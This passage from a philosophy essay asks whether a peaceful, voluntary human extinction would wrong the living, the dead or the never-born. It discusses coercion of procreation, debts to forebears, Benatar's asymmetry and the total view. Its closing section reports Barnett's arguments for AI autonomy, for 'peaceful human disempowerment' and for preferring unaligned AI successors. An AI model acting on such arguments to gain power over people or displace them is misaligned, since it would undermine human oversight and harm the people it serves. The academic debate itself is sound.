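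Each member still ought to help set up a fair way of finding diggers and then do their share, which for most people would mean paying. Plackovic applies the same idea to children. In his example, two couples will starve in old age unless they have three children between them. One couple would make good parents, and the other are violent drinkers. He concludes that the good couple should raise the children and the drinkers should compensate them. He thinks the duty should generally depend on whether people can have children, how well they would bring them up and how much they would have to sacrifice.

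Both arguments rest on the needs of living people. The whole group may not refuse, because the thirsty have a claim to water and the patients have a claim to nursing. Plackovic accepts that there would be no duty to have children if machines did nearly all the work and nobody had a strong complaint about the end of society's institutions. He calls this a science-fiction scenario that nobody currently needs to consider, but it is close to the one that matters for a peaceful extinction, in which nobody's needs would go unmet and so nobody would be wronged if everyone refused to have children.

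### A thousand survivors

Suppose an epidemic leaves only 500 women and 500 men alive, all young and fertile. Machines supply whatever they need and will look after them in old age. The species will recover if 200 of the women have three children each, but every woman would rather not.

Most of the survivors would nevertheless like humanity to continue. Suppose its survival is worth 10 to each of them, and having three children is a burden of 30 to a mother. The total benefit is 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 and the total burden is 200 × 30 = 6,000, so the survivors as a whole would gain. But each mother loses 30 and gains at most 10, so she would be 20 worse off even if humanity would die out without her children.

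If the settlement relies on *volunteers*, it violates nobody's rights. Some women might volunteer out of love for humanity or a sense of duty. But there might be too few of them, and the most conscientious women would bear the whole burden while 800 people benefited without contributing.

*Incentives* would share the burden more fairly. If all 1,000 people contribute 6, the settlement can pay each mother 30. A mother ends up with 10 − 30 − 6 + 30 = 4, and everyone else with 10 − 6 = 4, so they all do better than if humanity ended. A woman who refuses the payment keeps control of her body and everything else she is entitled to. Stopping her food ration would be a threat, even if the settlement called extra food for mothers an incentive.

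Where machines already supply nearly everything, it may be hard to find a payment worth 30, though help with childcare could reduce the cost itself. If survival were worth only 5 to each person, the total benefit would be 5,000, less than the cost, so no system of payments could make everyone better off. Anyone who still thought the settlement should continue would need a reason beyond the survivors' own interests.

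A *lottery* would give each woman a two-in-five chance of selection. It is fair among the women, but men can't share the pregnancies, and it might select people who would make terrible parents. Whether it breaches anyone's rights depends on what happens if a selected woman refuses. If she agreed to take part, the others can accuse her of breaking a promise, but they may not make her pregnant against her will, just as surgeons may not operate on a patient who withdraws her consent. If she never agreed, the lottery only determines whom the settlement will force. People would not accept compulsory kidney donation just because the hospital drew names fairly.

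Compelling people to have children could mean forced insemination, or a ban on contraception and abortion. Both breach bodily rights, since they take away a woman's control over whether she becomes or remains pregnant. In 1966, Romania's communist government banned most abortions and restricted contraception. Births almost doubled the next year, then fell as people found ways around the law, and thousands of women died after illegal abortions. China's one-child policy, which used compulsion to limit births, led to forced abortions and abandoned children, as Bioethics Today's *Climate Change & Bioethics* notes.

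Plackovic defends some enforcement by comparing procreation to conscription. A country under attack may require fit young people to risk their lives, and he thinks the burden of pregnancy on a woman could similarly be smaller than the burden on people who would otherwise lack basic necessities. But none of the thousand survivors will lack them. The strongest complaint comes from someone who would have liked humanity to continue, and it is far weaker than that of someone facing an invading army.

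The comparison is more troubling if there are no machines and the survivors will starve in old age without children. Plackovic finds it hard to see how the discomfort of a normal pregnancy could outweigh somebody's death from thirst. But people who think a dying stranger has no claim to Ana's kidney already believe that desperate need does not give someone control of another person's body. They would have to reject conscription too, or explain why it is different.

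According to Plackovic, Gheaus thinks a requirement to have children could plausibly be legitimate if artificial wombs meant that nobody had to carry a pregnancy. The settlement would still need eggs and sperm, and taking them by force would breach bodily rights. Somebody would also have to bring up the children. Gheaus worries that parents who have children only out of duty may not love them, which would give the children a complaint of their own. Plackovic suspects most parents would come to love them anyway, though he admits this is an unsettled empirical question.

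### A reason, a duty and a right to enforce it

The example involves three claims, each of which needs its own argument. The first is that the survivors together have a *reason* to continue the species. The second is that some particular woman has a *duty* to have children. The third is that others have a *right to enforce* that duty.

A duty does not by itself give others the right to enforce it. Plackovic's example is a bystander who could easily save someone from drowning. She has a duty to help, but nobody may throw her into the water to make her do so. He thinks milder penalties can be legitimate, as in countries that punish people for failing to attempt an easy rescue. But pregnancy demands more than an easy rescue, and a fine large enough to make childlessness unaffordable would be hard to distinguish from force.

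Gheaus goes further and thinks that if people voluntarily stopped having children, states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps even use coercion. She recognises significant moral objections to coercion but finds none decisive. The philosopher Sarah Conly (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, reaches a similar conclusion about limits on births. She argues that the state may impose appropriate penalties when population growth threatens others' welfare, though she observes that most people think parents have a right to have a child even when they morally shouldn't. Both arguments rely on serious harm to other people, so neither supports coercion where childlessness causes no such harm.

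It is also uncertain whether a collective reason creates an individual duty. A fishing town has an excellent reason to run a lifeboat, but no resident has a duty to risk her life at sea, and the town may not conscript a crew. Because of that reason, the residents should still pay for the boat, train anyone willing and make sure that volunteers don't lose their jobs. If nobody volunteers even then, the town will fail to do something it had good reason to do, but no resident will have failed in a duty.

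The town's residents ought to make it easier to volunteer, so the town's reason isn't open to the objection that a group's reason is empty if it requires nothing of anyone. It can also count in favour of joining the crew without making it wrong to refuse. Saul Smilansky (1995) takes a similar view of procreation in *Is There a Moral Obligation to Have Children?* He thinks a strict obligation to have children is rare, but that more moderate moral considerations can favour having them.

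Some philosophers, including Tim Mulgan in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, hold that any acceptable moral theory must respect the intuition that people have no obligation to have children and no obligation not to. The intuition is strong, but people formed it in a world where, as Sidgwick noted, there was no danger of too few births, so it may be a less reliable guide to what the thousand survivors should do. The case for bodily rights does not have this weakness, because a forced pregnancy is just as invasive whether there are eight billion people or a thousand.

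So someone can consistently believe that humanity has a reason to continue, perhaps the one the philosopher Johann Frick thinks every generation has, while denying that any woman must have a child or that anyone may force her to. On this view, the thousand survivors ought to offer parents generous help and share the cost. If they do and fewer than 200 women still volunteer, humanity will end. That may be a terrible loss, but none of the survivors will have violated another's rights or committed what Sidgwick called the greatest of conceivable crimes.

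## Would it wrong the dead or those who are never born?

Even if the last people wrong nobody alive, the dead or the never-born might still have a complaint. In Parfit's thousand-year case, everyone freely trades their fertility for a life of a thousand years instead of the eighty they now expect. Since everyone alive gains and consents, anyone with a complaint must have died before the discovery that made the trade possible, or be someone who would have been born after it.

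Parfit objected that the end of history would be a much worse outcome, but this doesn't identify anyone the living would have wronged.

### What the dead could complain of

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who defended the claims of possible people in 2019, also argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong forebears who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity". It would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

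Their main thought experiment, which they restate in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, concerns a liver transplant. Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even though Michael set no conditions and would have lost the ten years whatever Jeff did.

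Kaczmarek and Beard generalise this case into what they call the *Unfinished Business Account*. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If he then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. They now think the account may be too narrow. If Michael had given up ten years so that Jeff could gain five, Jeff would still seem to wrong him by wasting the five.

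To apply to the dead, the account also requires that duties can outlast the people to whom we owe them. If Michael dies in a car crash a week after the operation, Jeff still doesn't seem free to start drinking. Michael acquired his claim while he was alive, so he needn't be looking on from somewhere for Jeff's duty to survive him, just as Ben still has to keep the promise he made to his late father.

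Many people alive today have benefited from sacrifices by people they never met. Kaczmarek and Beard mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders during Cold War false alarms and helped avert a nuclear exchange. The risks they took will have made another thousand generations possible if humanity lasts that long, but the two men will have achieved much less if it dies out through childlessness. On this view, the people who let that happen would wrong Petrov and Arkhipov.

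Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. More than five billion people have been born since Petrov's false alarm in 1983, so one might think his decision has already brought great benefits. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile and that the debt is never settled. Whether the living must do more depends on how much difference they could make, how much they would have to give up, and how willing they are to bear such burdens anyway.

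She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. A nuclear war in 1962 would have prevented most people now alive from being born, so avoiding it did not make them better off. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that people are still grateful to those who prevented it, and that this gratitude doesn't seem misplaced. They add that the argument doesn't require future people to have a claim to be created. Their good lives matter to the argument only because they would make past people's sacrifices more worthwhile, so the argument can appeal even to someone who thinks that every wrong needs a victim.

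### Intentions, ransom and the body

Most people who made sacrifices were not thinking about the survival of the species. A soldier who died in 1944 may have died for his friends, and a mother who went hungry probably did so for her children. It is not obvious how an extinction centuries later would let either of them down.

Kaczmarek and Beard reply that benefactors expect others to respond to moral reasons, not to the benefactors' wishes and hopes. Tycho Brahe, for example, spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, and on his deathbed in 1601 he reportedly asked Johannes Kepler to use the measurements to support Brahe's own system, in which the Sun circles the Earth. Kepler instead used them to show that the planets move around the Sun in ellipses, which made Brahe's life's work far more worthwhile. If that didn't wrong Brahe, then the soldier's intentions may not settle what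 people owe him either.

However, if the wishes of the dead don't determine what would make their sacrifices worthwhile, the argument depends on a separate judgement that a longer human future would be good. Kaczmarek and Beard assume that good lives are good for the people who live them. Someone who thinks that nothing of value is lost when people stop having children will say that the soldier's sacrifice has already achieved everything it could. The argument can't show that there is a loss, only how a loss might wrong somebody.

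The account also covers only voluntary sacrifices that people had no duty to make. Conscripts and slaves often lost more than volunteers did, but not by choice, so their suffering does not create a debt of this kind.

Another worry is that if unrequested sacrifices create duties, the dead could make unreasonable demands of the living. A man could fast to death to endow a monastery and thereby oblige his descendants to become monks. Kaczmarek and Beard accept two limits that rule this out. Nobody can oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than she made herself, and obligations to the past should be decisive only if they broadly fit the long-term interests of the living and their idea of a good life.

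These limits also release many people from any duty to continue the species. In Parfit's case, someone who refused the treatment in order to have children would give up about 920 years of life. If forgoing a gain counts as a sacrifice, no forebear made one as large, because none had so many years to give up. In an ordinary peaceful extinction, people would give up much less by having children, and certainly less than a soldier who gave his life. But people who don't want children usually have an idea of a good life without them, so the second limit would release most of these people.

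An example from Finneron-Burns supports the same conclusion. Someone gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. Finneron-Burns thinks the neighbours betray no trust, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified if they desperately want a change of lifestyle. If wanting a new kitchen can justify the betrayal, then surely wanting to avoid pregnancy and two decades of childcare can too.

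The claim is weakest when meeting it would require the use of someone's body. Suppose, to adapt another of Finneron-Burns's examples, that Ana promised her dying grandmother she would have children. This promise is explicit, and her grandmother can no longer release her from it. Ana may feel guilty if she breaks it, but few people would say that she must go through a pregnancy she doesn't want, and nobody may force her to. Forebears who never met Ana, and to whom she promised nothing, can hardly have a stronger claim on her body than her grandmother has.

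Kaczmarek and Beard can accept this, since they take into account the burden on the person who has the duty. They would say that Ana still does something *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a reason against it which other reasons may outweigh. That reason could still support less demanding duties, such as a duty for people who don't want children to help pay for raising other people's. If people let humanity die out when they could have kept it going with almost no sacrifice, the dead would have a stronger complaint.

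### Finishing what humanity has started

An older idea, also called "unfinished business", doesn't involve debts to anyone. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested it in *On maximizing happiness* (1978). Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity was in the middle of long endeavours. He regarded this as a personal preference and didn't expect it to persuade others.

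In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn the feeling into a reason. Some activities have *perpetuation-value*, meaning it is good for them to continue. Others have *progress-value*, because they aim at a worthwhile goal and it is good to get closer to it. Knutzen's main example of progress-value is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. Art seems to have no such goal. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." Extinction now would end both science and art, but only science would be left incomplete.

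Knutzen holds that finishing such a project has value beyond the well-being it produces. Suppose humanity could either last for a very long time with little cultural development, or last for a shorter time but reach its full cultural potential. People are equally happy on average in both futures, so the longer one contains more happiness in total. Someone could still prefer the shorter future without being mistaken, because it may be more meaningful.

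Knutzen considers the objection that this resembles the pointless exercise of arranging people with lamps into a huge pattern that would look beautiful from space, when nobody will ever see it from there. Knutzen replies that science is different because it aims at something valuable, and because people can take part in it and identify with it. That seems right as long as there are people to take part in science and identify with it.

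The idea could support a complaint by the dead. Knutzen compares science to a relay race over several lifetimes, in which early runners such as Brahe share in the victory even though they don't live to see it. If later people abandon the work, Brahe loses his share in a larger achievement. But relay runners agree to run, whereas people are born without having agreed to continue Brahe's work. A woman who inherits her father's half-built boat may have a reason to finish it, but she doesn't wrong him if she spends her time on something else.

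Knutzen is sceptical that duties to the dead explain why extinction would be bad. Knutzen writes that it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution to humanity's achievements. On this view, it matters that someone finishes the work, no matter who. This is an impersonal reason to continue, and it would disappear if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile projects.

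### Could AI systems finish the work?

After a peaceful extinction, AI systems would still be there to continue the effort to understand nature. Knutzen writes of future human beings doing this, but the goal isn't specific to any species.

AI systems that have no experiences and understand nothing could perhaps produce a complete theory of physics and store it on a disk in an empty world. That would be much like the pattern of lamps that nobody sees. If they do understand what they discover, and pursue questions they learned from human scientists, they would be more like Kepler continuing Brahe's work. Handfield's view that cultural continuity is what matters would support counting this as success. Someone who values humanity finishing the work itself will disagree, because the AI systems would not be part of humanity.

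Asking whether the AI systems would belong to humanity doesn't help much. Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers who discuss extinction use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. One would first have to decide what about humanity is worth continuing.

Whether AI successors could satisfy the dead depends partly on what the dead made sacrifices for. Brahe worked to advance knowledge, and AI astronomers might make his work more worthwhile than any human successors could. A nurse who caught a fatal disease while vaccinating villagers gave her life for people's health. After human extinction, there would be no people left to be healthy, and advances in astronomy would not serve her cause. AI systems could make her sacrifice more worthwhile only if their own lives could go well and she had helped make those lives possible.

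Some of the dead would no doubt have been appalled to learn that machines would replace their descendants. Kaczmarek and Beard can't easily appeal to this, because they hold that the wishes of benefactors don't determine what others owe them. If they are right, AI systems with flourishing lives could repay much of the debt to the dead. Giving weight to the wish for human descendants would avoid this conclusion, but then the dead's other wishes would seem to deserve weight too, including the wish many of them had that their descendants keep their religion or marry within it.

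### Can you wrong someone by not creating them?

The people who would have been born have much more at stake than the dead, since they stand to gain or lose their whole lives. Feinberg, Weinberg and Finneron-Burns would say they have no complaint, because nobody has an interest in existing before they exist.

One of several replies that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss starts from the fact that people can wrong someone without harming him. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has still failed to consider the pedestrian's interests. Perhaps a couple who decide against having a child similarly fail to consider the child's interests. Finneron-Burns answers that the driver ignores the position of someone who could actually be on the road. People in that position have an interest in not being hit, but being in a position doesn't give anyone an interest in existing.

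Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to build on Parfit's idea of *existential benefits*. Parfit imagined that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Causing Sam to have such a life would clearly harm him. Parfit concluded that the suffering is bad for Sam in itself, not because never existing would have been better for him. If Sam had never existed, there would have been no Sam for whom anything was better. Parfit argued that, in the same way, a happy life must benefit the person who gets it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her.

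Beard and Kaczmarek argue that this also answers Weinberg. On their view, people have an interest in the kind of life they get, not in existence as such. Sam would have an interest in not having his life, and someone with a neutral life would have no interest either way.

Suppose Ana could have a daughter, Mia, whose life would be happy, but decides not to. Beard and Kaczmarek go further and say that Ana has failed to take account of an interest Mia would have had, because she rejected an outcome that would have been good for Mia. Contractualists usually ask only whether a principle would burden someone, but Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why failing to benefit someone shouldn't count as well.

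The case for existential benefits seems fairly strong, but it supports this further step less strongly. Sam exists in the outcome where someone has wronged him, so he can complain about it. Mia exists only if Ana has her, and then she has nothing to complain about. Bennett made a similar point about miserable lives. He argued that if creating a miserable person is wrong, it is wrong because an actual person will be miserable, not because misery threatens a merely possible person.

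Parfit, too, did not say that Ana would wrong Mia. He wrote that people who receive good lives have reason to be grateful, while nobody has reason for regret if those people are never created. He thought it morally more important to avoid giving people reasons for regret than to give them reasons for gratitude, but only as a matter of degree. Ana may therefore have some reason to give Mia a life she would be grateful for, but people have reasons to do many generous things that they don't owe to anyone.

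### A victim for every missed conception

If it wrongs Mia not to create her, it presumably wrongs every other happy child whom Ana could have had. A woman releases roughly 400 eggs in her lifetime, and any of some 200 million sperm might fertilise one of them on a given occasion. If Ana and her partner tried once for each egg, that would make

400 × 200 million = 80 billion

possible children, each of them a different person. If Ana stays childless, she leaves all 80 billion uncreated. If her neighbour has ten children, she leaves only ten fewer. Everyone who uses contraception, goes to bed early or marries one person instead of another would have billions of victims. A peaceful extinction would then be hard to distinguish from a baby boom by the number of possible people it wronged.

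Saying that Ana has a duty only to create one of the 80 billion, no matter which, doesn't avoid this problem. None of them would then have a claim to be created by her, so we still wouldn't have found anyone she wrongs by not having a child.

Beard and Kaczmarek recognise this danger, which they call "ethical paralysis". They suggest that contractualists could avoid it by giving less weight to claims to existence.

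It is hard to find a weight that produces the result they need. Suppose Mia's life would be worth 80 to her, and having her would cost Ana 4. If *w* is the weight of a claim to existence, Ana remains free not to have Mia only if

80*w* < 4,

which means that *w* must be less than one-twentieth. But with so low a weight, Mia's claim loses. If the numbers are similar for everyone else, so does each possible child's claim against each possible parent. Contractualists compare the claims of individuals one at a time and don't add them together, so it makes no difference that billions of possible people have such claims. A peaceful extinction would not wrong any of them, all things considered. With a higher weight it would wrong them, but so would Ana's decision today.

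The result could change if children became much less of a burden. Suppose that artificial wombs and machine nannies reduced Ana's burden from 4 to 1. With a weight of one-thirtieth, she would be free to remain childless today but not in that future, since 80/30 is about 2.7, which is less than 4 but more than 1. Claims to existence would therefore be most persuasive in a world with very capable AI systems, such as the one where a peaceful extinction might take place. But even if the species was safe and the planet already held twenty billion people, Ana would have to keep having children until the burden of another one exceeded 2.7.

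### Benatar's asymmetry

Antinatalists, who think it is wrong or at least regrettable to have children, believe that people who are never born have had a lucky escape. The thought is ancient. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, trace it to the Greek myth of Silenus, who told King Midas that the best thing for human beings is not to be born. Its best-known modern defence is Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure, which looks like this when applied to Mia:

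| | If Mia exists | If Mia never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good, because there is none |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar accepts that, by this reasoning, coming into existence is a harm even for someone whose life is blissful except for a single pinprick. If so, a peaceful extinction wouldn't wrong the people who are never born, because it would spare every one of them a harm.

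One might object that Mia does gain something by existing, because pleasure is good and its absence merely neutral. Benatar replies with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the ability to recover quickly. The ability is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy. The analogy isn't convincing, because a quick recovery is useful only to someone who gets ill. Pleasure isn't just a remedy for pain, since people enjoy music even when nothing is wrong with them.

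The main difficulty is that if Mia never exists, there is nobody for whom the absence of pain could be good. Benatar answers that we judge it by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But by that standard the absence of pleasure is bad, because she would have had an interest in pleasure too. If the absence of pleasure is not bad, on the grounds that nobody misses it, then the absence of pain is not good either, because nobody enjoys the relief. Either way, the two rows of the table should match, and whether Mia's life would be a harm depends on how much pain and pleasure it would contain.

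Parfit raised much the same objection to the view that coming into existence can be bad for people but never good for them. He thought it fairly plausible that all harms and benefits depend on comparisons, and fairly plausible that none do, but he found it impossible to accept that benefits depend on them and harms don't.

Benatar defends the asymmetry mainly by arguing that it explains some common beliefs. Most people think we have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. People also feel sorry for those who suffer in distant countries, but nobody mourns the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. But Bennett and Narveson, who count only the happiness and misery of actual people, can explain the beliefs about procreation more simply, without implying that a happy child has a complaint about being born.

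Häyry and Sukenick, who defend antinatalism, call the asymmetry "incomprehensible" and offer a different argument. They think that human life has no higher purpose, and that having children can give people a sense of purpose only if others manipulated them into thinking so before they could make up their own minds. In their view, parents who manipulate their children in this way corrupt themselves morally. They offer this conclusion to people who share their outlook and do not claim that it is universally valid. Their argument also seems to be an objection to a certain kind of upbringing, which parents could avoid by raising their children to decide for themselves whether to have a family.

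Without the asymmetry, an antinatalist can still say that a peaceful extinction would prevent a great deal of suffering. Benatar might add that this is good even if it isn't good for anyone. But anyone who appeals to this impersonal reason has to explain why the happiness that would also be prevented shouldn't count against extinction.

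## Would the loss of future happy lives make it wrong?

For many philosophers, the main objection to a peaceful extinction is that it would prevent future happiness. If most human lives are worth living, extinction would prevent an enormous number of good ones. On this view, the missing happiness is an impersonal loss, so the objection could succeed even if Mia and the other possible children have no complaint.

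### The argument from additional lives

Frick calls this objection the *argument from additional lives*. He argues against it in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), where it runs roughly as follows:

1. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will live in the future, and most of them will have lives worth living.
2. Other things being equal, each additional life worth living makes the world better.
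3. So the world will be much better if humanity survives than if it dies out.
4. We have a moral reason to make the world better.
5. So we have a strong moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave an early version of this argument in 1978, essentially that life is good for most people who have it, so it is better if more people do. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists Kavka with Parfit and Bostrom among those who think extinction matters so much because so many flourishing lives could still lie ahead.

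Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the loss of future lives matters greatly, by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. With today's population, the last 1% would be 80 million people, a small addition to almost eight billion deaths. But in The Psychologist's summary of his reasoning, even a tiny group of survivors could continue civilisation for millions of years. A peaceful extinction would involve none of the deaths in Parfit's example, but humanity would lose the same future.

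The claim that most future lives will be good is a forecast, and Parfit himself became less sure of it. According to Mogensen, in the last book published in his lifetime Parfit asks whether future joy will outweigh future suffering, and says only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher Todd May is more pessimistic because of the torment people inflict on animals. If humanity kept factory farming for another ten thousand years, the animals' misery could exceed all the human happiness. Anyone who expects that, and accepts the rest of the argument, should welcome a peaceful extinction.

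### The total view

The usual basis for the claim that each good life improves the world is the *total view*. It measures how good an outcome is by adding up the well-being in every life:

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

A life worth living has a positive *w*, so adding such a life raises *V* unless it lowers someone else's well-being by at least as much.

On this view, a peaceful extinction can be almost as bad as a violent one. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, and count each year of happy life as one unit. The human future is then worth

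8 billion × 1,000,000 = 8,000 trillion units.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, or 8 billion × 40 = 0.32 trillion units in total. A violent extinction tomorrow would destroy those years along with the rest of the future. A peaceful extinction would spare those years but still eliminate more than 99.99% of the total. If humanity would otherwise have lasted only another thousand years, the remaining years of people now alive would make up 4% of the total. The calculation ignores the pain and terror of a violent end, but these would have to be extraordinarily large to be comparable to the loss of a million years of human life.

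The total view thus supports Sidgwick's judgement that a universal refusal to have children would be a terrible crime. But the view only ranks outcomes and doesn't determine what people may do to bring them about. A classical utilitarian adds that we must always choose the best available outcome. Someone else could accept the ranking and still think that people's rights limit how we may pursue the best outcome. That person would condemn a massacre far more strongly than a peaceful extinction, even though the outcomes are almost equally bad, and would not let a government force anyone to have children.

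The view also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. If Mia's life would be worth 80 to her and having her would cost Ana 4, the world would be better by 76 if Ana had her. The same would be true of a second child and a tenth, as long as the benefits exceeded the costs. Parfit called another difficulty the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Ten billion people whose lives are each worth 80 have a total well-being of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are each worth 1, barely worth living, have a total of 1,000 billion. The total view ranks the second population higher.

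### Is it neutral to add a happy person?

When a couple with two children decide not to have a third, most of us don't think they have made the world worse, even if the third child would have been happy. The philosopher John Broome named this the *intuition of neutrality*. It matches Narveson's view that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. If the intuition is right, the argument from additional lives fails at its second step.

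Few people extend the intuition to miserable lives. Most agree with Narveson that a child's expected misery is a reason not to have the child. Philosophers call this combination of views the *procreation asymmetry*. Applied to the whole human future, it seems to support extinction. Suppose a million more people will live, 999,000 with a well-being of 50 and 1,000 with a well-being of −10. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count in full, this future is worth −10,000, which is worse than an empty world. The same reasoning applies to almost any realistic future, because almost all would include some miserable lives.

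One could avoid this by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones but add no value beyond that. The million lives would then be neither better nor worse than an empty world. Mogensen has argued in a separate paper that the asymmetry does not support antinatalism.

Broome's objection to neutrality is more basic. He compares worlds by listing the well-being of the same four people, whom we can call Ann, Bob, Cat and Dee:

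- R = (5, 3, 5, no one)
- S = (5, 3, 5, 3)
- T = (5, 3, 5, 5)

In world R, Dee never exists. Worlds S and T are the same as R except that Dee exists, with a well-being of 3 in S and 5 in T. Suppose that adding a happy person always leaves a world exactly as good as it was. Then S and T are both exactly as good as R, so they must be equally good. But T is better than S, because Dee is better off in T and nobody is worse off. Therefore, adding a happy person does not always leave a world exactly as good as it was.

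Adding a person can still be neutral at one level of well-being, called the critical level. If that level is 3, each extra life adds its well-being minus 3, so S is as good as R and T is better by 2. But this gives up most of the intuition, because any future life above the critical level would improve the world, and the argument from additional lives would apply again. A critical level of 3 also implies that adding a person with a well-being of 2, whose life is worth living, makes the world worse.

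### Incommensurable worlds

A better defence of the intuition denies that "neutral" means "equally good". Sometimes neither of two things is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good either. Philosophers call such things *incommensurable*. Suppose a student can't rank a career in law above or below one in music. If the law firm offers £500 a year more, law becomes slightly better, but she may still be unable to rank it above music. If the two careers had been equally good before, the extra £500 would have made law the better career.

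R may be incommensurable with both S and T in the same way. Then T can be better than S without contradiction. Adding Dee would make the world neither better nor worse if her well-being fell within a range that includes 3 and 5.

Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is *greedy*, meaning that it stops good and bad things from counting when they ought to. In a fourth world, U = (5, 3, 4, 5), Cat has 1 less than in S and Dee has 2 more, so U seems better than S. If R were better than U, it would also have to be better than S. But R and S are incommensurable, so R is not better than S, and therefore not better than U.

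Yet moving from R to U harms Cat, which is bad, and adds Dee, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, these changes should make U worse than R, but U is no worse.

The same reasoning applies to larger harms. In one possible future, a war kills a billion people, but a trillion people live afterwards, each with a well-being of 5. Without the war, the same trillion people would each have a well-being of 3. Their total gain is so large that the future with the war is plausibly better than the future without it. If so, and if a peaceful extinction is not better than the future without the war, it can't be better than the future with the war either. People who feel that creating happy people can't make up for killing others will find this disturbing.

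Frick defends the intuition of neutrality against the objection by arguing that incommensurable things are greedy in everyday life too. If the law firm cuts the salary by £500, that is bad, but law may still be no worse than music. Nobody takes this as proof that the two careers were comparable all along. Broome could answer that law has advantages over music that can make up for the lower salary, while adding Dee, if it really is neutral, has no advantage that could make up for the harm to Cat.

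Frick's wider theory of well-being suggests a further answer. He holds that our reasons to promote a person's well-being depend on that person's existence, much as the duty to keep promises depends on having made them. On this account, neutrality is mainly about what we have reason to do, not how to rank worlds. Dee's happiness gives us no reason to create her, but Cat's well-being gives us a strong reason not to harm Cat. So it could be wrong to choose U over R even if U is not a worse world.

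This seems to be the more promising defence, but it rejects the common assumption that we can decide what to do by first ranking the possible outcomes. If we accept this defence, the happiness of people who never come to exist gives the last generation no reason to have children. Frick still believes we have reason to keep humanity going, but he bases that reason on humanity's final value rather than on the number of happy lives.

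### Could AI lives replace human ones?

The total view counts any being whose life can go well or badly, whether or not it is human. According to Mogensen, many philosophers think a being's interests matter in their own right if it is sentient, meaning it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some think having preferences would be enough, even without consciousness. If AI systems qualify, their good lives add to the total just as ours do.

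Whether AI lives would make up for the missing human ones depends on what would otherwise have happened. If a trillion contented AI systems will exist whether or not people have children, their happiness is the same in both futures, so it doesn't compensate for the missing human lives. On the total view, the absence of human beings is then still a loss, though a relatively small one.

But people and AI systems might compete for land and energy. Suppose the resources that support one human life worth 80 could instead support ten AI lives worth 60 each. Each person who isn't born would then free up resources for 600 units of well-being instead of 80, so the total view would favour succession. Digital minds might have a further advantage. Mogensen reports the suggestion that they could be extremely good or extremely bad for the value of the future, because copying them would take few resources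 and they might have kinds of experience that no animal could have.

Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality can't use this argument, because if creating a happy human doesn't improve the world, neither does creating a happy machine.

In January 2025, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave an impartial argument for human decline in a comment on the forum post presenting the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Barnett pointed out that Europe's aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the industrial revolution. We don't usually regret this, because many of them continued to live well and most other people gained. Barnett argued that people could likewise gain from trade with AI systems that have different goals, and that these systems might have interests that matter in their own right.

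Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) states the case more fully. We let children grow up, acquire the freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful. If an AI system has the mental capacities that entitle a person to those freedoms, Barnett sees no reason to withhold them merely because the system is made of silicon.

However, the "peaceful human disempowerment" that Barnett defends there does not involve extinction. People keep their rights and property, live alongside the AI systems, and presumably can go on having children. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which Barnett posted in 2024, comes closer to defending succession. It argues that utilitarians might even prefer AI systems that don't share human preferences, despite human extinction, if those systems turned resources into well-being more efficiently. Barnett thinks human extinction caused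 by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. That reason doesn't apply when people die of old age. Barnett calls concern for the species apart from its members "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist.

Barnett also connected the argument with low birth rates. In a short post in February 2024, Barnett observed that total utilitarianism generally recommends large populations, that human population growth has slowed, and that AI could remove this limit on population. Faster AI development could then be a form of "population accelerationism".

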